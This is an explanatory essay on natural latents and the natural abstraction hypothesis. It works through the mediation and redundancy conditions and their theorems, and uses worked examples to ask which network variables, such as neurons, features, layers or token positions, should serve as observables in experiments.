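# Which network variables should count as observables in tests of natural abstraction

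## What do the mediation and redundancy tests ask of the variables they are run on?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different minds learning about the same environment will end up with roughly the same concepts, because the concepts reflect patterns in the environment more than quirks of the learner. *A visual guide to natural latents*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a field of mixed tulips and sunflowers. Someone who knows no botany sees two kinds of plant at a glance, whereas nobody would expect a stranger to work out from a few examples what counted as polite in Victorian society. If the hypothesis also holds for artificial neural networks, people could hope to read a network's internal concepts and check that a machine told to grow tulips has the same concept of a tulip as its owner.

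Some everyday evidence supports convergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. They also note that trained networks seem to contain many concepts that humans recognise. These observations don't guarantee convergence, and Wentworth and Lorell try to find conditions that would.

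Their answer is the natural latent, a particular kind of summary variable. A latent variable is one that researchers don't measure directly but add to a model to explain the variables they do measure, which are the observables, X_1 to X_n. In the flower field, the observables could be height and colour, and the latent would be species. Within either species, height doesn't help predict colour. Either observable is also enough to identify the species, since the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips short and red. A natural latent must meet precise versions of these two conditions.

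### Entropy and mutual information

The precise versions need two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Y) of a variable Y measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with ten equally likely values has about 3.32 bits, and a constant has zero. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. When it is zero, X determines Y. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y on average, and it is the same if X and Y are swapped.

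*A visual guide to natural latents* uses two variables, X and Y, that take ten values each and are always both low or both high. Learning X cuts the possible values of Y from ten to five. The entropy of Y drops from 3.32 bits to 2.32, so the two variables share exactly 1 bit. That bit is the label "low or high", which is a natural latent of the pair.

### The two conditions

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent of one another given Λ. Whatever they have in common, they have in common through Λ. Real cases rarely satisfy this exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits per sample that it costs to encode data from one distribution with a code built for another. Here the first distribution is the true one, and the second is what the true one would be if mediation held:

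D_KL( P(Λ, X_1, ..., X_n) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X_1|Λ) · ... · P(X_n|Λ) ) ≤ ε_med

With just two observables the left-hand side equals I(X_1; X_2 | Λ), the information they still share given Λ.

Redundancy is the other condition. Λ is redundant over the observables if each one of them, alone, determines it. In the approximate version each observable may leave a little uncertainty:

H(Λ|X_i) ≤ ε_red for every i

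Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that passes the redundancy test a "redund". A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, exactly or within stated errors.

The standard example for these tests is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in each of several separate chunks of the gas. Temperature is redundant over the chunks because it can be estimated very precisely from any one of them. It also mediates between them because, given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk don't help predict those of another, provided that the chunks are not too close together. Both results depend on a sensible choice of chunks, since a single molecule gives a poor estimate of the temperature, and neighbouring slivers of gas affect each other in ways that the temperature does not capture.

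Satisfying one condition means little without the other, because a trivial latent can do it. A constant latent is perfectly redundant over any observables, since there is no uncertainty about its value, but it mediates only if the observables are independent. A latent that records the complete state of every observable always mediates but usually fails redundancy badly. *A visual guide to natural latents* goes through both cases, which are a useful check on any experiment.

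The definition also doesn't specify how small an error has to be. In one of the guide's examples, a two-valued latent leaves 0.9 bits of shared information unexplained, which the guide counts as approximate mediation if 0.9 bits is small for one's purposes. That error would be large for observables with about three bits of entropy but negligible for a chunk of gas.

Many sets of variables have no natural latent. In the exact case with two observables, redundancy means that Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) for some functions f_1 and f_2, so either observable alone determines Λ. Mediation means that X_1 and X_2 are independent given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists exactly when the observables fit this pattern. Most distributions do not, so nearly all the interesting cases are approximate, and a test on a network could come out negative.

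### A mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if one latent, Λ, mediates between the observables and another latent, Λ′, is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund". For two observables, X_1 and X_2, the intuition is that Λ is the only channel between them. Anything that can be read off X_1 alone and also off X_2 alone must have come through Λ, so it can be read off Λ too.

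For two observables the approximate version is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but a short calculation with entropies gets to the same place. Start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X_1 would remove and the part that it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X_1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X_1). The term before it can only grow if X_2 joins Λ′, and the chain rule then gives

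I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) + I(X_1; Λ′ | Λ, X_2) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X_2)

Adding up, H(Λ′|Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′, one for each observable.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of this. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and regards every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is an approximate redund, because the first batch determines it completely and the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The average is about this size because the two medians are likely to disagree only if the bias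 lies within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%. In that range, the uncertainty is close to a full bit.

The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Since one of the two redundancy errors is zero, the calculation above tightens this bound to 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this refinement as an exercise.

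If the observables are single flips, the median of each is just the flip itself. With Carol's flat prior, a first head raises the chance of a second head to two thirds, so the second flip leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1. Using smaller observables therefore raises the redundancy error from 0.058 bits to nearly the maximum, even with the same coin and the same recipe for the latent.

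### Translation between two agents

The theorem matters when two agents have different concepts. Alice and Bob have models that make identical predictions about the same observables, X_1 and X_2, but the models may use quite different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. Each latent must mediate, meaning that it fully accounts for the connection between X_1 and X_2. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

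If Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, it is a redund, and because Bob's latent is a mediator, his latent determines hers. When these conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left in Alice's latent given Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so the two latents carry the same information.

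The converse also holds. X_1 trivially mediates between X_1 and X_2, so Bob could use X_1 as his latent. Alice's guarantee then holds only if X_1 determines Λ_A. Bob could equally well use X_2, so X_2 must determine Λ_A too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Bob can choose any mediator, natural latents are therefore the only latents with such a guarantee.

This result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only conditionally. Agents have a reason to share a concept where a natural latent exists, but the result doesn't show how often one exists or whether a trained network will represent it. Wentworth and Lorell offer a heuristic argument on the last point. Because a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redund, a system that has limited bandwidth or must cope with losing some of its inputs should often tend to track it.

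### Strong and weak redundancy

The literature on natural latents uses two versions of the redundancy condition. Under strong redundancy, each observable determines Λ on its own. Under weak redundancy, Λ only has to be recoverable from the remaining observables together after any one is dropped. The versions are equivalent for two observables, since dropping one leaves one, but they differ greatly for the thousands of observables a network can have.

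Wentworth and Lorell formally define redundancy in its strong form, but their example of a biased die relies on the weak form. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias, while a single roll gives almost no information about it. They note that the error bound for weak redundancy is poor because it grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. This turns weak redundancy into strong redundancy, but it requires someone to choose the groups.

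A small calculation shows how much the weak and strong redundancy tests differ. Suppose 100 bad thermometers measure a normally distributed temperature, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as the temperature. The readings are independent given the temperature, so mediation is exact. Any n readings carry ½ log₂(1 + n) bits of information about the temperature, so all 100 carry 3.33 bits and one carries 0.5. Compared with all 100, a single reading falls short by 2.83 bits, 50 readings by 0.49, and 99 by 0.007. The temperature therefore fails the strong test, which uses one reading, and easily passes the weak test, which uses 99. Splitting the readings into two groups of 50 gives a result in between.

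Weak redundancy can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose 98 of 100 observables are independent coin flips and the other two are copies of one further flip. That further flip is an exact weak natural latent of all 100, because it explains the only dependence among them and at least one copy remains after any one observable is removed. But the other 98 observables carry no information about it, so it fails the strong condition by a full bit for each of them.

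*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, a forum post from March 2026, explains when a strong natural latent can be built. Condensation is Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, in which a model has a separate latent for each group of observables that shares something. From a good condensation, one can always build a weak natural latent over any set of observables by collecting all the latents that feed into more than one of them. A strong natural latent also requires the set to have almost no structure at lower levels, so that anything shared by some of its members is shared by all of them. If two observables share something that the others don't, the condition fails. This makes it hard to meet in a network, where some units are bound to be more closely related than others.

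Versions of the redundancy test also differ in whether Λ may contain randomness of its own. *A visual guide to natural latents* defines redundancy as I(Λ; X_2 | X_1) = 0 and the same with the observables exchanged, which is looser than H(Λ|X_1) = 0. A latent with an unrelated coin flip attached can pass the looser test, but it fails the stricter one because no observable reveals the flip. The thermometer figures above use the looser form. For a quantity that varies continuously, the stricter form makes sense only after rounding. In the forum version of their paper, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that an earlier draft used the looser, "stochastic" latents, and that the stricter, "deterministic" ones give much cleaner guarantees.

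The August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof, but one step was invalid. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It shows that if two observables with finitely many values have a stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor. The constant was first 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. This is reassuring in theory, but the bound is still loose for experiments, since a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 0.96 bits. Published errors are also not always measured in the same way. Lorell (2025) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, for a result that had failed under KL.

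### The parts of a network

Running either test on a trained network requires choosing which of the network's numbers to use as X_1, X_2 and so on.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers in those steps that are adjusted during training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A neuron, the smallest unit usually discussed, applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a single number. A layer is a stage of the computation in which many units operate in parallel, and their outputs become inputs to the next stage.

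Most language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position in the sequence, the network keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its own results to it. One could treat the layers as observables and compare the stream after layer 5 with the stream after layer 20, or treat the token positions as observables and compare the stream at the third token with the stream at the thirtieth.

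A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions. The individual numbers are its coordinates, which depend on the choice of axes, called a basis. For example, rotating the axes so that the first passes through the point (3, 4) changes its coordinates to (5, 0). The rotation preserves the information in the vector as a whole but changes the information in each coordinate, and the mediation and redundancy conditions apply to separate variables.

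A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations in a more readable form, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features, and in good cases each one responds to something a person can name, such as text in French. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from activations. For a discrete latent, the probe's average prediction error in bits on a large enough set of fresh examples gives an upper estimate of H(Λ|X_i), so probes are well suited to testing redundancy.

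A seed is the number that starts the random number generator used in training. It sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different weights, so whole networks can also serve as observables, one per seed.

The theory does not specify which of these candidates to use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof assumes Alice and Bob already divide X into the same pieces. They usually picture the pieces as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this, and they do not explain how the agreement comes about. This gap is easy to overlook for a gas, because distance gives everyone much the same way to divide the container. A network's activations can be divided by neuron, feature, layer or position, and the coin example showed that changing the pieces can turn a near pass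 into a near total failure. A more general objection is that the definition depends on the variables one starts from. The translation guarantee also depends on shared pieces, because it covers two agents with different latents over the same X_1 and X_2. If Alice divides the activations into neurons and Bob divides them into features, they have no common X_1 and X_2, so the theorem does not apply.

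## Should the observables be parts of the world or parts of the network?

Neurons, features, layers and token positions are parts of a network. But in the theory's examples, the observables are parts of the world, such as chunks of gas or batches of coin flips, and the latent belongs to someone's model of that world. A researcher could follow these examples with a trained network in two ways.

In the agent design, the network takes the place of Alice or Bob. The observables are pieces of its data, such as two patches of an image or two passages of text, and the researcher reads the latent from the network's activations. In the system design, the network takes the place of the gas. The observables are parts of the network, and the latent summarises what those parts have in common. The two designs are easy to confuse because both involve activations and the same two conditions, but passing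 the test means something different in each.

### The network as an agent

*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from the same research programme as the theorems, describes the agent design with a die. Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob models the same string with a large neural network. The first 100 numbers are X_1 and the next 100 are X_2. Alice's latent is the bias of the die, which is approximately natural over the two batches. (Each batch gives only a coarse estimate of it. With a fair die, 100 rolls typically pin down the chance of each face to within about 4 percentage points.)

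An interpretability researcher now looks inside Bob's network. If some activations mediate between the batches, they must encode the bias, perhaps along with much else. If the researcher can estimate some activations from either batch alone, the bias must determine those activations, but they could contain less information than the bias does, for example only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that meet both conditions carry approximately the same information as the bias. These results follow from applying the theorem that a mediator determines a redund to Alice's latent and the network's.

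A pass in the agent design would be valuable because it connects something inside the network to the things outside that it represents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* contrasts this with reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, a common goal in interpretability that doesn't make that connection.

It has some gaps. Mediation alone again means little, since the network could keep a copy of the first 100 numbers. Low conditional entropy guarantees only that some function maps the activations to the bias. That function could be very complicated, and the network might never use the information.

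Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree about X_1 and X_2, though the two may disagree about everything else. A person and a network will agree only roughly, even about X_1 and X_2. Wentworth and Lorell have no general guarantee for approximate agreement, although they think a version of the theory based on idealised universal predictors helps to some extent. Some things people care about may also not be recoverable from ordinary sensor data, in which case they fail the redundancy condition whatever the network's internals are like.

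Researchers also have to decide how to divide the data into observables. Wentworth prefers to work with image generators because he thinks pixels are closer to the physical world than words, which are already high-level descriptions. Other researchers disagreed when he explained this at the end of 2024. One objected that images are a mess of coloured dots taken from one camera angle, whereas text maps much more directly onto concepts people understand. I think that directness counts against text as a test of natural abstraction, because people have already done the abstracting when one of the observables is the word "dog".

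### The network as the system

In the system design, the researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations. Each part of the network then has a distribution of values, and the values of different parts can be statistically dependent. The theorem about mediators and redunds holds for any random variables, so it applies to these values.

If the observables are parts of the network, Alice and Bob are two researchers studying the same network. If they divide it into the same parts, run it on the same dataset, and so agree about how the parts vary together, a pass guarantees that Alice can translate her latent into Bob's description of the network. The test doesn't compare the network's concepts with a person's, just as finding that temperature is natural over chunks of gas doesn't mean that the gas has a concept of temperature.

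The latent might also be something uninteresting, such as the overall brightness of an image or the length of a text. Brightness could affect nearly every part of a vision network, and length could affect nearly every part of a language model, so either might do well on both conditions. To find out what a latent stands for, the researcher has to compare it with the inputs, and the system design leaves the inputs out.

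The dataset affects how the parts of a network depend on one another. A network with no internal randomness computes the same activations from the same input, so all the variation in its parts comes from variation in the inputs. The complete input is therefore always an exact mediator between the parts, though a useless one. Adding a batch of black images to the dataset would make many parts of the network depend on one another in a new way, even with the same weights.

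### One network, two verdicts

A small example, worked out here, shows that neither kind of pass implies the other. Each image has a left patch and a right patch of the same colour, C, which is red or blue with equal probability. The left patch has a texture, D, which is rough or smooth with equal probability, and the right patch has its own, unrelated texture.

Network 1 has two units, one that stores the colour and one that stores the left texture. Network 2 also has two units, but both store the left texture. The table gives the errors, in bits, when the latent is the colour for Network 1 and the left texture for Network 2.

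| Network and latent | Observables | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1, colour | The two patches | 0 | 0 |
| Network 1, colour | The two units | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2, left texture | The two patches | 1 | 1 |
| Network 2, left texture | The two units | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 has learned the one thing the patches share, so its colour unit passes perfectly in the agent design. It fails in the system design because the texture unit carries no information about the colour. Network 2 passes perfectly in the system design, but its latent carries no information about the right patch. A report that "the network contains a natural latent" would be true of both networks but would mean something quite different for each.

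There is a partial bridge between the designs. Suppose that Λ is redundant over two pieces of data with error ε_red, and that several parts of a network, A_1, A_2 and so on, each mediate between those pieces with error at most ε_med. Applying the theorem to each part in turn gives

H(Λ|A_j) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red for every j

so Λ is redundant over the parts of the network as well. This is a way to get from the agent design to half of a pass in the system design. The other half doesn't follow, because the parts may share information that Λ leaves out. The requirement is also strong, since every part must carry everything that links the two pieces of data. In Network 1, the texture unit doesn't.

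### Two lines of work on natural abstraction

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (December 2025), Wentworth divided his work with Lorell into a "territory-first" line and a "mind-first" line. This division does not correspond to the distinction between the designs.

Territory-first work looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries useful to any observer. In the gas, again the main example, molecular collisions amplify any uncertainty about the starting conditions until almost all information about them is lost. After a short time, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help anyone predict what the gas will do, however the observer's mind works. This line of work was the main motivation for natural latents and had been the pair's main focus for several years.

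Mind-first work begins with trained networks. A researcher would train a network on data from the physical world, ideally images or video, study how it represents that world, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets to see what stays the same. Researchers hope to find general laws for how networks come to represent patterns in data, without first knowing what the patterns are. They could then use those laws to read natural abstractions out of networks.

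Wentworth describes the mind-first line as "much more wide open". He lists a few tools that may help, including singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss (the error that training reduces). He writes that natural latents might also be relevant if one views the network itself as a low-level system with some high-level logic embedded in it. This approach is the system design. He adds that it doesn't answer the central question of how structure in the environment comes to be represented.

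So the system design applies the territory-first method, treating a network as the territory. The agent design starts from a fact about the world, that some latent is natural over pieces of data, and uses it to identify something inside a network. Neither design explains why training puts a latent in a particular place or format.

The workflow Wentworth expects for large networks is consistent with either design. Asked how to find natural latents in the language model Llama, he said one would typically find some internal signal by any method, then check whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables. He called it an open question whether the checks should be statistical, using many samples, or rely on an understanding of the network's mechanism.

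This is a sensible way to look for candidates, because the conditions apply to a latent wherever it came from. The problem is that "some choice of variables" leaves the choice to the researcher. In the example above, a researcher who found Network 2's texture signal could get a perfect score or a total failure, depending on whether they chose units or patches. If they were free to choose after seeing the results, they could easily find a choice that passes.

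### What the agenda has tried

The original plan was to test the hypothesis mostly on simulated worlds. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) reported on six months of work towards three kinds of experiment. Two would have simulated a physical system in detail and measured the information that distant parts share, to see whether a small summary captured it and whether people would recognise that summary. The third would have trained a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looked for those abstractions inside the predictor. The observables in all three would have been parts of the simulated world. Only the third, which fits the agent design, would have involved a trained network.

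He had a proof of concept for linear systems. In a randomly wired linear model, two distant regions of 110 variables each were connected through only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counted. Attempts to extend this to realistic systems failed quickly. Brute-force computation of what distant regions share requires sums over an enormous number of possibilities, and linear approximations didn't avoid this problem because chaos depends on a system's behaviour over large regions. His work over the six months instead led to theorems, including the "Telephone Theorem", by which information either survives perfectly over long distances or eventually disappears.

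The experiments on trained networks came later and were much rougher. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes a program that would take in a trained network and output the natural summaries it has learned. As a first step, Wentworth suggested training two networks with different architectures on the same data until both fit it perfectly. The experimenter would find small changes to the data that move the first network's weights in the directions where its loss has the greatest curvature, then calculate how the same changes would move the second network's weights. Wentworth predicted that the second network's weights would also move in the directions where its own loss has the greatest curvature.

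He tried this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. A handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he was looking for mattered little. This is unsurprising if he used the usual classification loss. With two classes, an example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This product is 0.25 for a borderline example and 0.001 for one the network gets right with 99.9% confidence, so one borderline image can outweigh hundreds of easy ones.

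This experiment had no observables in the theory's sense. The training data and the weights varied, but Wentworth didn't propose a latent or test whether anything became independent given one. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about natural latents. A positive result would also have been weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, two networks that both fit the data perfectly must behave very similarly, and that alone could give them similar curvature.

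His next experiment is much closer to a real test. He took a small generative network, which turns a list of input numbers into an image, and calculated how a small change in each input would affect each pixel. He then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the combinations of inputs that affected the image most. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same image, that image could change in roughly the same ways in both.

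He also compared separate chunks of the image. If natural abstraction held locally, non-adjacent chunks should depend strongly on the same few input directions and otherwise be sensitive to different ones. He found this prediction "basically correct". The observables were chunks of the generated image and the candidate latent was a small set of directions inside the network, so this was the agent design with a rough version of both conditions.

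I would still not put much weight on this calculation. The image is a function of the inputs, so the full list of inputs always mediates between the chunks. The only interesting finding is that a few directions were enough. The calculation also describes small changes around one image at a time. Wentworth called it "rough heuristic testing" and said it revealed little about the insides of networks in general.

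After the work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell made a more ambitious attempt. From late 2023, they spent three or four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generation network. Users would edit natural latents inside the network, and they hoped the edits would match human concepts, such as moving one person's head. It didn't work very well. Wentworth later said the results were about as good as those from the small generator, but that they had aimed for much more this time. They came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because it taught them so little.

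A commenter on Wentworth's work has suggested a more direct approach: training a network to output Λ. The inputs would be the observables, such as the sites of a simulated magnet or the pixels of cat pictures. Training would penalise any dependence left among the inputs once Λ is known, as well as any unnecessary information in Λ. The experimenter could then compare the learned Λ with the summaries that other networks or human scientists use.

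The theory gives this recipe some support, because an exact natural latent, where one exists, is the smallest mediator. But the training would produce some Λ even where no natural latent exists. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs agree 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The network could mediate perfectly between them by copying the first input, but knowing the second input would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that copy. The experimenter would therefore have to check redundancy separately. The proposal also puts the observables in the data, so it would find natural latents of the world and leave open whether an ordinary network represents them.

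### The complaint about experiments

In a March 2023 LessWrong post, critics of the agenda worried that there had been no major empirical tests. The project had been announced almost two years earlier, and testing was the original reason for developing the theory. The critics also thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same features.

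Wentworth agreed that there had been few experiments. He said he ran them when they helped him get to the right answers, not to produce defensible proof for other people. In his MNIST checks, he had looked at information shared over a distance, not redundancy or minimal mediators. He also argued that the theory's unsettled details made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. In the discussion of *The Pragmascope Idea*, he had written that it was not yet clear how to match the theory's variables to things in a neural network.

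That is a fair defence of a research style, and it is hard to test a theory whose variables nobody has located. But it leaves outsiders with only a few informal descriptions and no published error figures for either condition.

Little seems to have changed since. None of the 2025 titles on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page mentions a test of both conditions on a trained network, although titles are only a rough guide and someone may have published one elsewhere. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work on the topic full time. Most of the outputs it lists are theoretical.

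*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) proposes that a trained network's activity mirrors the regularities and redundancies in its training data, and develops methods for splitting that activity into recurring "chunks". This resembles the system design, except that the method extracts the units from the activity instead of starting with a fixed list. But patterns could recur without being independent given any summary, so finding them does not test mediation.

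*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) is closer to the mind-first question. It develops a mathematical theory of how training produces abstract representations and tests its predictions on small image networks. The networks learned a task based on objects' shape and colour, with 1,000 examples per class, while object size, object orientation, floor colour and wall colour varied at random. Across 20 seeds, the final layer's representations of shape and colour were less abstract when the initial weights were larger and more abstract when the network was deeper. Within an eight-layer network, representations were more abstract in later layers than in earlier ones.

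The experimenters knew the right latents in advance, knowledge Wentworth hopes eventually not to need, and they didn't test mediation or redundancy. Their results still point to a possible problem for the agent design. The shapes and colours in the data were the same whatever the starting weights, so a latent that is natural over the data could be easy to read from one network and hard to read from another that differed only in having larger starting weights.

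## How can a change of variables alone change the result?

The patches and the units in the two-network example gave different results, which is unsurprising because they held different information. A harder problem for the theory is that the result can change even when the new observables contain exactly the same information as the old ones, written in different variables.

In the March 2023 post *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that every definition Wentworth had proposed started from some division of the system into variables. This matters because reasonable divisions can give different answers, even for a system of two particles.

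### Two particles, two descriptions

Two particles sit on a line, either both to the right of its midpoint or both to the left, so you can infer the side from either particle's position. Physicists often describe such a pair instead by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. Only the centre of mass then gives the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

Chan, Lang and Jenner make the point without numbers, but numbers are easy to add. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

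X_1 = 3S + N_1 and X_2 = 3S + N_2

where N_1 and N_2 are independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Someone who checks only whether X_1 is positive will get the side wrong 0.13% of the time, which leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty about S. Using the exact value of X_1 brings this down to 0.006 bits. The same is true of X_2, and S mediates exactly because the noise terms are independent. S is a very good natural latent.

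We can replace X_1 and X_2 with their centre of mass, M = (X_1 + X_2)/2, and their difference, D = X_1 − X_2. S cancels out of D, leaving N_1 − N_2. M is 3S plus the average of the noise terms, and for normally distributed noise of equal variance, that average is independent of the difference. So M and D are independent, and D carries no information about S. The redundancy error of S rises from 0.006 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued latent.

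No other latent does better. M and D are independent, so a constant mediates between them. The theorem that a mediator determines a redund then implies that any latent's entropy is at most the sum of its two redundancy errors, so the errors of a latent with 1 bit of entropy must total at least 1 bit.

Switching from X_1 and X_2 to M and D loses no information, since X_1 = M + D/2 and X_2 = M − D/2. Apart from scale, the switch rotates the axes by 45 degrees, and the error grows with the angle. After a rotation of 15 degrees, the worse of the two new variables leaves 0.07 bits of uncertainty about S. After 30 degrees, it leaves 0.45 bits. An experimenter would still find the latent if the axes were slightly wrong, but would conclude that there was no latent if they were badly wrong.

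Chan, Lang and Jenner accept that many practical settings may have one intuitively right set of variables. They call this extremely speculative and add that, even if it is true, nobody has a good theory for extracting those variables from a system.

### Which changes are harmless?

Cubing a single observable X_1, or converting it to inches, doesn't change any entropy or divergence in the two conditions, because the change can be undone. If X_1 is itself a list of numbers, the same is true of rotating the axes within that list. Discarding part of an observable can't raise the mediation error but can raise the redundancy error, as happened above when only the sign of X_1 was left.

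Measured redundancy can depend on how a variable is encoded even where true redundancy doesn't, because entropies don't reflect how hard an encoding is to undo. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A variable and its permuted version share all their information, yet nobody could work out the first from the second. A probe that computes only a weighted sum can fail to recover a variable after much milder scrambling.

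Copying an observable is not harmless. With n observables, the mediation error works out as

H(X_1|Λ) + ... + H(X_n|Λ) − H(X_1, ..., X_n|Λ)

A second copy of X_1 adds another H(X_1|Λ) to the sum and leaves the last term unchanged. The error therefore rises by exactly the uncertainty about X_1 that remains once Λ is known, and it stays the same only if Λ determines X_1. If the experimenter rounds the particles' positions to the nearest tenth and lists particle 1 twice by mistake, the mediation error of S rises from 0 to about 5.4 bits.

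Under weak redundancy, the same mistake creates a natural latent. Let Λ be X_1, and let the observables be X_1, its copy and X_2. Given Λ, the first two are fixed, so the three observables are independent. If any one observable is dropped, either X_1 or its copy remains, so Λ can still be recovered. Λ is therefore an exact weak natural latent, even though it contains every detail of particle 1, including its private noise. This could easily happen by accident in a network, because the residual stream carries much of its content forward from one layer to the next.

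Merging observables makes the tests easier to pass. If X_1 and X_2 become one observable, it carries at least as much information about Λ as either did alone, so the strong redundancy error can't rise. The mediation error falls by I(X_1; X_2|Λ), because information the two share given Λ no longer counts toward it. A latent that passes on one partition therefore passes on every coarser one.

Coarse partitions are useful for rejecting candidates, but a pass on a coarse partition is weaker evidence than a pass on a fine one. In the extreme case, if the experimenter merges the whole system into one observable, there is nothing to mediate between, so every function of the system passes.

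The rule about merging applies only to strong redundancy. With weak redundancy, dropping a larger piece loses more information. For the 100 thermometers, dropping one of two batches of 50 loses about 70 times as many bits as dropping a single reading.

Splitting observables gives the experimenter even more freedom. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader imagines taking one doughnut a day from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asks whether the link between the first two boxes rules out a natural latent for all three. Another commenter suggests splitting each doughnut into a size and a flavour, then looking for a latent over the sizes alone, but warns that one can do this with almost any set of variables, even unrelated ones, by searching for parts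 that happen to have something in common.

### Four bits and three pairings

Merging variables can also produce conflicting answers. For example, suppose four bits are random except that the number of 1s is always even, which leaves eight equally likely strings. Any three of the bits are independent, and together they determine the fourth.

In the first choice of variables, each of the four bits is a separate observable. Any two bits are independent, so a latent that each of them reveals must be a constant. But a constant does not mediate between the four bits, because the parity rule still makes them dependent, so there is no exact natural latent.

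Now suppose we pair bit 1 with bit 2, and bit 3 with bit 4. Bits 1 and 2 differ exactly when bits 3 and 4 differ, so whether the bits in a pair differ is a one-bit latent that can be determined from either pair. The two pairs are independent given this latent, so it is exactly natural.

Pairing bit 1 with bit 3, and bit 2 with bit 4, works just as well, but the natural latent is then whether bits 1 and 3 differ. The table lists the mediation error followed by the redundancy error, both in bits.

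| Latent | Four single bits | Pairs 1–2 and 3–4 | Pairs 1–3 and 2–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| All four bits | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Whether bits 1 and 2 differ | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Whether bits 1 and 3 differ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice pairs the bits one way and Bob pairs them the other way, each will find a natural latent with zero error, but the two latents will be independent. (The remaining pairing gives a third natural latent, which is independent of each of the others but determined by the two together.) This doesn't contradict the translation theorem, which requires Alice and Bob to use the same observables. But it means that zero error is no evidence that the experimenter grouped the variables correctly.

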